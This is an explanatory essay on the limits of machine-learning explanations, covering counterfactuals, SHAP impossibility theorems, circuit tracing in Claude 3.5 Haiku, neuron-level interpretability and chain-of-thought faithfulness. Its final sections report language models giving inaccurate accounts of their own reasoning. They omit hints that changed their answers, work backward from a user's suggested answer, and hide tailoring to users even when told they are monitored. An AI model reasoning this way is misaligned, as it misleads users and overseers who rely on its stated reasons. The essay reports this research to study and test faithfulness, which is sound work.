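All four statements are true. Under the first set of costs, the nearest counterfactual involves the shops, which might make an applicant suspicious. Under the second, it is the familiar figure of 90. There is some reason to use the second set, since people cannot undo a missed payment and may not want to change their phone number.

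Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to a student's data that would produce an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search using a plain squared distance raised the grade average to 5.3, outside the expected range, and barely changed the exam score. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each variable, the grade average rose only to 3.4 and the exam score rose to 33.4.

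Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Likewise, the figure of 90 does not show that the prefix and the shop codes were irrelevant just because it leaves them unchanged. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

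### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A negative attribution for income can be worthless as evidence that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, for models that add up a separate function of each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on that variable's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

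Suppose two models score applicants only by income, and both give 0.5 at an income of 45 and 1.0 at the reference income of 50. For an applicant earning 45, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference score, which is −0.5 in both models. But the score rises steadily from 45 to 50 in one model, while in the other it dips just above 45 before it climbs. Nobody can tell from the attribution which model produced it, so nobody can tell whether a small pay rise would raise or lower the applicant's score.

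The general theorem concerns any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways a model might behave near a case, such as rising or falling with income. Bilodeau and colleagues define the test's specificity as its guaranteed chance of being right about every model of the first kind, and its sensitivity as the same for the second kind. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

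Tossing a coin does just as well, achieving 0.5 for each. The theorem requires that some of the possible models can bend freely outside the region of interest, as moderately sized neural networks can. Linear models cannot, and attributions describe them correctly. But even for a family of one-variable formulas too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

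A worst-case guarantee can fail because of models that no one would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in a variable would raise the output, and whether the model responded to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly, sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, but on images every method was close to guessing.

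Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs and measure how the output changes. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined. An auditor could use this method on a small group of suspicious inputs, but it requires access to the model, which an applicant with only a refusal letter does not have.

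### A definition of informative

Those theorems concern specific questions about a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an explanation supports any firm conclusion about how the model treats other cases. They first published the work in August 2025 and gave it a new central definition in a revision of 30 November 2026.

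The definition starts from what the recipient already knows, expressed as a set of functions that the model could be, for example all decision trees. Learning the applicant's score reduces this set to the functions that give that score. Learning the explanation reduces it further, to those that would also yield the same explanation. Now draw some other people at random. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that the second reduction rules out at least one combination of outputs for these people that was possible after the first. If F_predict and F_explain are the two reduced sets, and the subscript S restricts them to a random sample S, the condition is

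Pr( F_explain,S ⊊ F_predict,S ) > 0

This sets a very low bar, since ruling out a single combination is enough. Many explanations still fail it.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule that usually leads to the same outcome) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
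| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the output changes at a limited rate and the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | the model is any of these |
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |

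The proof for SHAP shows why a tree's depth matters. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for data that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income. A deep tree can put each of the other people in a small region that contains no such data and give them any output there. It can keep the average the same by changing outputs elsewhere, so the applicant's explanation doesn't change whatever outputs the others get. But a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so a large enough sample can use them all up, and the explanation then constrains the tree's outputs.

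A correct explanation can still be uninformative. In models that add up a separate function of each variable, SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, yet Günther and colleagues prove that it remains uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily complex. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. By this definition, an auditor with thousands of refusal letters would be no better off than with one, apart from knowing the decisions themselves.

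However, the definition requires certainty. Some of the trees it allows are so contrived that no training procedure would be likely to produce them, and an auditor who considers some models more likely than others might learn something from many explanations. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future research. Their theorems also assume continuous inputs such as income, so they do not directly cover the yes-or-no inputs behind the neighbourhood detector. The theorems show that an explanation alone provides no guarantee when the model could be arbitrarily complex.

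A provider can supply the guarantee separately by disclosing a limit on the model's depth or on how fast its output changes, or by proving that no nearer counterfactual exists. Counterfactual software usually relies on searches that cannot prove this. If the lender could prove it, and gave the applicant the second set of costs in the table above along with the figure of 90, the applicant would know that every change with a distance below 4.5 still leads to refusal. One such change is to a clean payment record and an income of 55. A colleague from another part of the city with exactly that record and income would have been approved, so the two of them would have reason to ask why the applicant would still be refused.

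An informative explanation may still reveal nothing about the detector. For example, "Everyone with an income below 60 and at least one missed payment gets a refusal" is an anchor without exceptions for the credit model, and it supports firm conclusions about many other people. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### Why valid explanations disagree

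Two explanations of the same refusal can differ and both be right, because they compare the applicant with different people and neither comparison is the only correct one. If the reference applicant in the Shapley calculation had the phone prefix but not the shop codes, the reference score would still be 1.0, but the prefix would receive 0 and the shop codes −3, instead of −1.5 each.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed had met such conflicts between explanations in their daily work. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the same research found median rank correlations below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs) between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. The 2026 paper argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different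 quantities. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs before interpreting their disagreement.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same SHAP software on the same model and the same person that produced different rankings, sometimes with a different variable in first place. A refused applicant could therefore receive a different main reason if the software were run again.

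The explanation an applicant receives also depends on which model the lender chose, and whoever chooses the model usually doesn't consider this. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. The models' calculations differ even where their decisions agree, so the disagreement is not an error in SHAP.

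### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Having many valid explanations is harmless, or even useful, when everyone wants the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these cooperative settings with adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because it knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 input variables, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A lender can choose the one least likely to cause trouble and still give a true explanation. Several research groups have shown that providers can also deliberately steer explanations.

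The recipient has little chance of noticing. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP charts for a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate with charts for the same classifier trained on random labels, and found the two sets hard to tell apart.

They attribute the difficulty to the absence of a "true internal reason" for a complex model's decision, which they say even experts who dig into the model could not find. They are right about dividing a score among input variables, since a split of −1.5 and −1.5 is no more correct than one of 0 and −3. But the claim is too strong when applied to mechanisms, because the unit h subtracts 3 points from this applicant's score whichever reference applicant is used. The ambiguity comes from expressing an interaction inside the model as a list of separate inputs.

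Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to ignore the provider's explanations. To check that the explanations have anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run it, and could then test its decisions directly instead, for instance by comparing outcomes between groups. This argument is convincing for explanations that the provider produces, but it does not establish how much an examiner can discover by running the model, which Bordt and colleagues describe as a matter for further research. It also does not help applicants, who cannot run the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise finds that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value to applicants in contesting a decision.

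### Explanations as hints for developers

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and reply that a hint does not need a guarantee if somebody can check it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This proved nothing by itself, but it gave the developers something to check. A simple word count confirmed that "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and that 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had picked up an accident of the dataset that could not be seen from its accuracy.

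*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this view of explanations in general, treating them as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that different methods disagree less about them. This makes the signals more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be uninformative. The critics accept the defenders' main point. Bordt and colleagues consider these methods useful for debugging and scientific discovery, and Günther and colleagues call them a useful heuristic for exploring data and finding errors in code. For linear models and shallow trees, the theorems support the defenders.

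A developer of the credit model could find the detector this way. The Shapley table gives −1.5 for the shop codes, so the developer might expect removing them to raise the score by 1.5, but it rises by 3. Removing only the prefix also raises it by 3, and removing both raises it by no more than that. The mismatch shows that the two inputs act together, and a map of the affected customers would then be enough to identify the detector. An applicant who receives the same table can't do this, because they have neither the model nor the other customers' addresses.

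## Experiments on the inside of models

A developer who finds the credit model's detector by removing inputs knows that the phone prefix and the shop codes act together, but not which part of the model combines them or what else that part does. To learn this, the developer has to change the model's internal values and observe the score. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps in such work: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part represents, working out how the parts interact, and testing the resulting account by intervening in the network.

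### Measuring the effect of one part

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its value to 0 or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching gives the part the value it has on some other input. In both cases the rest of the model then computes its output as usual, and the measured effect is

effect = f(x; h ← v) − f(x)

where f(x) is the normal output for input x, and f(x; h ← v) is the output when the researcher forces the unit h to take the value v. The table applies this to two applicants who both have an income of 45 and one missed payment.

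| Applicant | Value forced on h | Normal score | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0 | −4.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
| h = 1 | 0.02 (the average, if one applicant in fifty has h = 1) | −4.5 | −1.56 | +2.94 |
| h = 1 | −1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | +6 |
| h = 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| h = 0 | 1 (patched from the other applicant) | −1.5 | −4.5 | −3 |

Setting h to 0 changes the refused applicant's score by 3 points, which shows that the unit affects the score. The lender would still refuse the loan at the new score of −1.5, so a researcher who measured the decision instead of the score would have found no effect.

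The choice of applicants matters just as much. Ablation changes nothing for applicants who don't trigger the detector, so if one applicant in fifty has h = 1, the average effect over all applicants is 0.06 points. An auditor who ranked units by average effect could easily overlook h.

Forcing h to −1 turns the refusal into an approval. But h never takes that value in normal operation, so this experiment shows only that the score responds to h, not that the detector decided the case.

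### Finding parts to test

In the credit model, h is a single unit with a single job. Researchers have found that many neurons, the individual units of a large network, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose the credit model stored h in two neurons together with an unrelated internal feature g, so that

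n₁ = h + g and n₂ = h − g

Setting n₁ to 0 would disturb both features. But the average of the two neurons is h, so a researcher could intervene on that combination instead. Researchers call such a combination a direction. When there are more features than neurons, directions can't separate all of them perfectly, but the errors can stay small if only a few features are active at once.

Nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to find them. One type, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the original network's internal values from a small number of active features. Another type, the transcoder, learns to imitate what a block of neurons does with its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. In its simplest form a transcoder computes

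a = JumpReLU(W_enc x), ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the block's input, a contains the strengths of the features, and ŷ approximates the block's true output y. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Training minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ plus a penalty for active features, which keeps most features at 0 most of the time.

Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which each feature can contribute to the output of every later layer. They trained it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest dictionary had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token (a word or part of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so it missed a substantial part of what the neurons did. To label a feature, researchers mainly read passages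 that activate it.

### How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this dictionary to investigate how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

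Researchers first built a substitute for the model, with dictionary features in place of neurons. In a small 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that such a substitute chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases, when tested only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study one prompt, researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their values in the original. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

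The next step is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. The strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active the source is and w is the weight of the connection between them. A target's incoming connections add up to its value before the threshold. In the credit model, the refused applicant's prefix and shop codes each contribute 1 to h, a constant contributes −1, and the total is 1. The connection from h to the score is then 1 × (−3) = −3. This graph contains the intermediate step that the Shapley table lacked.

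Graphs of language models can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

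The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

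The inhibition experiments forced features to negative multiples of their normal values, much like setting h to −1. They show that the answer depends on the "Texas" features, but they don't show that the shortcut alone would have failed to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, to reduce the risk of fitting their explanation to the results. They warn that their technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

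"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An auditor who had to explain a particular harmful output could not count on the method working for it.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

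Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but the graph then cannot explain those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark B as the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation with a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs.

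The error nodes cause a different problem, since nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Such prompts are unlike most of the text from which the dictionary learned its features, and they are also the ones a safety auditor would most want to understand.

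By default, a graph shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and other features suppress them when the question is about a person familiar to the model. Explaining an invented answer may therefore require finding out why the declining features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the declining features by comparing prompts about familiar and unfamiliar people. An auditor of the credit model who traced only approvals in which h was 0 would have the same problem, because the detector would not appear in any of the graphs.

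Labels and groupings also depend on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A person would treat saying "during" as one step, but it corresponded to many narrower features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering to reduce the work of grouping features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which extends the method to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

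Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict interventions. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew much larger over further layers, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

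Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Rival circuits and false discoveries

Even a complete set of accurate measurements may fit more than one circuit. Suppose the credit model had a backup unit

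b = max(0, p + s − 1 − h)

and also subtracted 3 × b from the score. While h works normally, b is always 0. If a researcher sets h to 0, the backup switches on and the refused applicant's score stays at −4.5. Setting b to 0 makes no difference either. Ablating one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, yet ablating both raises the score by 3.

A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces every score could keep either h or b and delete the other. Recording the units in a normal run shows that h is the one at work, but in a large network both might be partly active. This ambiguity matters more for repair than for detection. Either circuit shows that the model penalises the combination of prefix and shop codes, but a developer who removes only h leaves the penalty in place.

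In 2025, Méloux and co-authors studied this problem in small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. In large models, the explanation also depends on the tool used. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", Ameisen and colleagues obtained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features with one kind of transcoder, while another kind merged them into features of the first layer. They acknowledge that the shorter account is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

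Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) say in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result from a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

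This could happen in credit scoring. An untrained network still mixes its inputs, so its units carry information about prefixes and shop codes. A researcher could find a combination of units that predicts where applicants live, even though the network had learned nothing about neighbourhoods. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against. One test of the neighbourhood detector would be to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If that produced an equally convincing detector, the original finding would be little evidence that the network had learned about neighbourhoods.

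### Sparse features on practical tasks

Researchers can also judge the parts they find by using them for a task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to use sparse autoencoder features to recognise harmful requests to a language model, including requests unlike the training examples. Classifiers built on these features did worse than simple linear classifiers trained directly on the model's internal values. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

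*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, lists several possible reasons. A dictionary reconstructs a network's internal values imperfectly, so a model that runs on the reconstruction performs worse. The method also assumes that concepts combine by addition, and the dictionary may not contain the concept a given task needs.

The result matters less for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because training a linear classifier requires labelled examples of its target, while training a dictionary doesn't.

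### Back to individual neurons

If dictionaries introduce their own errors, researchers could go back to studying the network's neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. They also traced circuits through neurons for the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals. These findings were surprising because Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used.

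In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was largely a misreading of the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view. The essay returns to InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers traced curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were interpretable. If this holds for other networks, developers could design models to be easier to audit.

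Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, which are counted separately. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

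The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knows this history sees one job that grew, but someone who sees only the final examples might count two. Cammarata says the percentages also change with how many weak activations one includes, and offers them as a rough guide.

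In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each run they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among its specialised neurons, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's function. Another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is easier than telling apart two similar passages, which a neighbourhood audit would probably require.

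The 92.2 per cent figure may not carry over to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models with public weights. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining one output from a larger model would involve many more of them.

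*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), posted on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, offers a reason why neurons had seemed confusing. It looks at both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

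Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, by averaging over many texts how small changes in that state affect later processing. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some of these texts give very noisy measurements, and introduces a version that discards the worst ones. Reading neurons this way doesn't require training a dictionary, but the labels depend on the J-lens, which researchers are still improving.

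Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In a lender's large model, several neurons might each reveal something about the neighbourhood. This would make the information easier to detect but harder to remove, since removing any one neuron might change little.

Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks, including audits for hidden behaviour. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a result similar to Google DeepMind's with sparse features. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

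### From tested inputs to a whole model

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and combining many graphs into a general account is difficult. The weights between features are the same for every prompt and can be used to map the whole model, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model's behaviour. Filtering out these pairs made the map easier to read, but may also have removed cases in which one feature consistently switches another off.

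The researchers came closest to a general account when they studied two-digit addition. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could record how each feature responded to every one. The model adds by combining several rough calculations, which is not the method it describes when asked. Even here, the researchers had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts alone. For example, they thought a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

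The interventions also had only partial success. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments showed that these features affect the last digit, but did not produce a rule that predicts every change.

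Nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive, so no comparable record exists for its behaviour in general. The neuron studies cover models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is unknown whether the techniques work on the leading companies' closed models, though some probably would. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere in Claude 3.5 Haiku but cannot guarantee it.

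## Tests of models that explain themselves in plain language

The credit model outputs only a score, so people have to work out the reasons for it. A language model can also write out reasons for its answers, in words an applicant or loan officer can read. If those reasons matched the model's computation, the same text would be both a human-interpretable and a mechanistic explanation. Researchers have tested for a match by comparing the stated reasons with a traced computation, or by changing the input and checking whether the stated reasons account for the change in the answer.

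### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding such a number, then to one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and then to one for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

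When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before. The answer is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. However, the answer leaves out the estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find.

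Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through automatic adjustments to its weights, and nothing in this process makes the description match the method.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It is active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

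The model described its addition only after it had answered. Language models can also write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so a chain of thought can help cause the answer. It can still mislead its reader. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. With the square root of 64, which the model can compute, it reached 8 whatever the user suggested. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, so the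 example does not show that tracing would expose misleading reasoning that nobody suspected.

### Hints that change the answer

Tracing takes too much work to repeat on thousands of answers. An easier test is to plant a hint in a question. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness.

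Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the kind of hint, but little on the model's size.

| Hint added to the question | Acknowledged, when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
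| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the first study and 74.8 per cent in the second. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The results also depend on the judging method. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and decided whether it relied on the hint. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh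 of the 12 models under Claude Sonnet 4's judgments and first under the second procedure.

People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their final answers. Brevity may explain some of the gap, though, since the prompt only asked the model to select an answer.

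More recent models have the same problem with a subtler influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, by giving them clues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clue is either a summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails, that reveals them. The researchers counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without a clue, and measured how often the decision to tailor the answer appeared in the chain of thought.

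All 15 models stated the preference less often when they had to infer it from raw material, and less often when the clue came from a software tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A lender's model that retrieved an applicant's records through software would work under the conditions where disclosure was rarest.

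Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted clues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in answers to ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions when that answer can't be right for both. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

### What readable reasoning still reveals

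An explanation that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incompleteness with inaccuracy, because any short narrative has to leave out most of what a network computes. On questions that require several steps, many of the chains of thought that hint tests flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. This is a good defence of the steps that the text contains, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to contest a decision, because the omitted hint had changed the answer in every flagged case.

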